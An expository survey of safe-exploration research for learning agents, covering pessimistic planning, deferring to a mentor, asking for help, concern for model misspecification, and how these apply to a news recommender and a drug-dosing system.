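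*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an extreme case called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Researchers get around this by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, telling the agent in advance what is safe, or letting it ask for help.

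Regret can also be the same for a disappointing agent and a disastrous one, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Suppose the world is worth 100 with no agent deployed. If the best possible agent would achieve 200 and the deployed one achieves 110, its regret is 90, although it has made things better. If the best possible agent would achieve 110 and the deployed one achieves 20, its regret is again 90. Marklund and colleagues measure damage as a fraction of the drop from the value with no agent to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. If such a world is worth 0, the second agent's damage is 80 percent.

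### Why an agent that must learn everything gets destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can still be optimal.

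Even this weak requirement forces the agent to keep trying every computable course of action that is available again and again. Suppose the agent takes one of them only three times. Some other computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give the maximum reward forever after a fourth try. The agent would never find out, so it wouldn't be optimal in that environment.

If one of these courses of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent will eventually be destroyed unless opportunities to take it stop arising. With a 1 percent chance each time, the agent survives 500 tries with probability 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of such opportunities incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has lost much of its power to act. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly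 maximal reward forever.

The theorem doesn't say how soon this happens, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out most computable environments from the start. It also doesn't apply to an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior, because that agent may stop exploring. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start is worth about 0.59 on a scale where never trying it is worth 0.50. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to action 1 never switching, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries action 1 again. It may miss a permanent reward, but this seems reasonable when exploring is dangerous.

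### Planning for the worst among credible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that is cautious itself and leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person or an existing safe policy. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It keeps its most probable models of the world until together they hold more than a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
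2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

If the worst-case value is 0.4, the mentor's sampled value is 0.7 and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15.

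Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. A mentor who tosses a fair coin averages 0.75, while the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

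(1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the prior probability of a "disaster version" of the true world. This version is identical to the true world until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever. No data from before the event can count against it, so its probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. The true model's probability rarely falls far, for the same reason that a poor prior rarely leads Thompson sampling to reject the truth. With a high enough β, the disaster version stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

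The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1 percent and its disaster version has a thousandth of that. To keep the risk below 5 percent, β must be at least 0.9999995. If the mentor acts first until the true model's probability reaches 90 percent, a β of about 0.99996 is enough. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, but a given β protects only against events whose disaster versions have enough prior probability.

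The theorems assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the mentor always answers. They also allow the agent unlimited computation, and they don't specify how long it will need its mentor.

### If the true world is not among the models

The guarantee of matching the mentor fails when the model class does not contain the true world. In the uniform-dominance example from Dai and colleagues, the agent becomes certain of a model that ranks the worse arm first. Once the agent places more than a share β of its belief on that model, it is the only one the agent still considers, so pessimism has no effect. If the mentor always pulls the better arm, the agent expects to gain nothing by deferring, so it keeps pulling the worse one and earns 0.5 per round while the mentor earns 1.0.

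The safety argument can still partly hold. Suppose the designer gives every model in the class a disaster version with a hundredth of its prior probability. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish a model from its disaster version, so the agent assigns about 1 percent of its belief to the disaster versions together, even if every model is wrong. With β = 0.995, the agent always considers at least one of them. It therefore won't cause the event unless the mentor chooses the action. This works only for events that the agent can recognise from its own record and the action it is about to take, such as giving a dose that no patient has had before.

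Practical model classes often contain no model that predicts normal results where the agent has data and disaster elsewhere. For example, no straight line predicts normal results at doses up to 3 mg and a disaster at 4 mg, so an agent that considers only straight lines won't guard against that disaster, however pessimistic it is. For safety, including models that predict such disasters may matter more than including the exactly correct model.

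*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the probability of harm from a proposed action in a similar way. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior probability, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. If δ is 5 percent and the prior probability is 1 percent, the bound is 2,000 times the largest product. If that product comes from a theory with a current probability of 10 percent that predicts a 0.1 percent chance of harm, the bound is 20 percent. The method gives no bound if the true theory's prior probability is zero.

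### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper uses a measure of similarity instead of a model of the world. It assumes that if a mentor took an action in one situation, the same action is nearly as good in a similar one. When the agent is about to take an action that the mentor hasn't demonstrated in any sufficiently similar situation, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random. It never needs to see its rewards, which is useful when harm is hard to observe.

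Some assumption of this kind about the mentor is necessary. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that in general an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, the agent can keep both its regret against the mentor and the number of questions it asks over T steps to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

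| Features | Questions in a million steps, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 530,000 |

With ten features, the rate of asking falls to 1 percent only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. The similarity measure can be wrong too. In the earlier drug example, doses of 3 and 4 mg look similar but have very different effects.

### The case against general pessimism

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be as unlikely to introduce a new cure as a new poison. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

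Another disadvantage is dependence on the mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes keeping an agent close to a cautious imitation of a trusted person. With high probability, the imitation gives no action a higher probability than that person would, and it uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose one credible model of the person gives action A 70 percent and action B 30 percent, while another gives each 50 percent. Taking the lower figure for each action gives 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B, which leaves 20 percent for asking. The paper acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. The agent's guarantees also don't protect against the mentor's mistakes.

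Pessimism can also leave an agent with no basis for choosing. Suppose one credible model predicts that a patient will die without an antibiotic, and another predicts that any dose will be fatal. Every choice, including doing nothing, then has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands the decision to its mentor. Without a mentor, it has no reason to prefer any action.

### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

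An agent could instead become more cautious only when its models explain the data badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that averages over its models, as a Bayesian does, but values each action under each model as

the minimum over distributions p of (expected reward under p + KL(p, q)/λ),

where q is the model's prediction and λ is the agent's concern that all its models are wrong. With λ close to zero the agent trusts its models, and a large λ brings it close to worst-case planning. This is the same formula that gave a pessimistic value for uncertain rewards in language-model training, but here λ changes with the evidence. It equals the average misfit per observation divided by a constant c, where the misfit measures how much better an unrestricted model could explain the data.

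In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns 0. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the agent's only models put that chance at 90 percent and 40 percent. The 40 percent model fits the data better, so an ordinary Bayesian eventually bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per round. For Lanzani's agent, the average misfit is about 0.08. With c = 0.1, λ is about 0.8 and the bet on tails has a value of −0.19, so the agent stays out. If 60 percent were among its models, λ would shrink to zero and the agent would bet on heads.

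Lanzani proves that with a suitable c, this rule earns nearly the guaranteed payoff or more when the models are wrong, and nearly the best payoff when they are right. Rules that react much more or much less strongly to misfit can't do both in every problem. But the right c depends on the problem, and the result requires one model to fit best whatever the agent does, so it doesn't cover bandit problems in which different actions favour different models.

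The agent's concern can also rise and fall indefinitely. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model fits well under a conservative policy but underestimates how much inflation varies under an aggressive one. While the bank is conservative, its concern falls until it tries the aggressive policy. The poor fit then raises its concern, and the bank switches back. Suppose the average misfit is 0 under the conservative policy and 0.2 under the aggressive one, c is 0.05, and the bank switches when λ passes 1. In the long run, the bank is aggressive a quarter of the time.

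The agent regains confidence by taking actions that its models already predict well, but this is little evidence of how well they predict other actions. Acting aggressively on that confidence would be dangerous if the aggressive action could do permanent damage. If a quarter of the agent's actions each have a 2 percent chance of ruin, its chance of surviving 200 steps is about 0.36. Concern about model error can also make a mistake worse. In Lanzani's example, a buyer already bids too little because he overlooks that higher asking prices go with better goods. His models fit badly, so he grows more cautious and may stop buying altogether.

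### Four facts that should decide the stance

No single attitude works in all these cases, so the choice should depend on facts about the situation.

Optimism requires that mistakes can be undone. *Learning to Undo* (2025) tested a learner that could return to an earlier state after a bad step. In two benchmark environments, it had over 99 percent fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary Q-learning and earned 55 to 66 percent more reward. The ability to go back mattered most. One of the method's estimates of which steps were reversible did harm when the learner used it without being able to go back.

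If an agent doesn't see its mistakes, an optimist's overestimates persist, and Lanzani's agent has no evidence of misfit to react to. Seeing the results of chosen actions is not enough to reveal a better action that a wrong model rates poorly, so the agent also needs some trials that are chosen without relying on its model.

If past data cover a good policy, pessimism can find one nearly as good without new risks, provided that the model's predictions for the recommended actions are accurate on held-out data. Without such coverage, pessimism may only repeat a poor policy.

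Being able to ask for help matters most when mistakes are permanent and the agent's data don't cover the situation. If the agent has no one to ask in such a situation, it should keep the existing practice, because neither optimism nor pessimism gives it a reliable way to choose.

| | News recommender | Drug-dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Can mistakes be undone? | Usually, since a dull article wastes one visit | Not always, since some side effects are permanent |
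| Does the agent see them? | It sees clicks within minutes, but only on articles it recommends | Tests show some effects, but others appear late or resemble the illness |
| Do past data cover a good policy? | Not for today's articles | Usually, for common doses and typical patients |
| Can it ask for help? | Editors can screen articles, but not every recommendation | A doctor can review unusual cases |

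The news recommender should be optimistic about which articles readers will like, and show some at random in case its model is wrong. With 10 million recommendations a day and 500 articles, choosing 1 percent at random shows each article about 200 times a day. That is enough to distinguish a click rate of 10 percent from 5 percent. The recommender can't learn from clicks whether an article is false or harmful, and a correction may not reach everyone who read the article. Editors should therefore decide which articles are eligible, and the recommender should explore only among those.

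The drug-dosing system should be pessimistic and choose among doses that doctors have often given to similar patients. The lowest dose isn't always the pessimistic choice, because too little treatment can also do permanent harm. The system should ask a doctor when a patient or dose is unlike those in its records, and follow the hospital's standard protocol if no doctor is available. A good fit at common doses isn't a reason to take more risk with uncommon ones. If the hospital wants to learn about uncommon doses, it should run a trial in which doctors monitor the patients and can stop the trial early.
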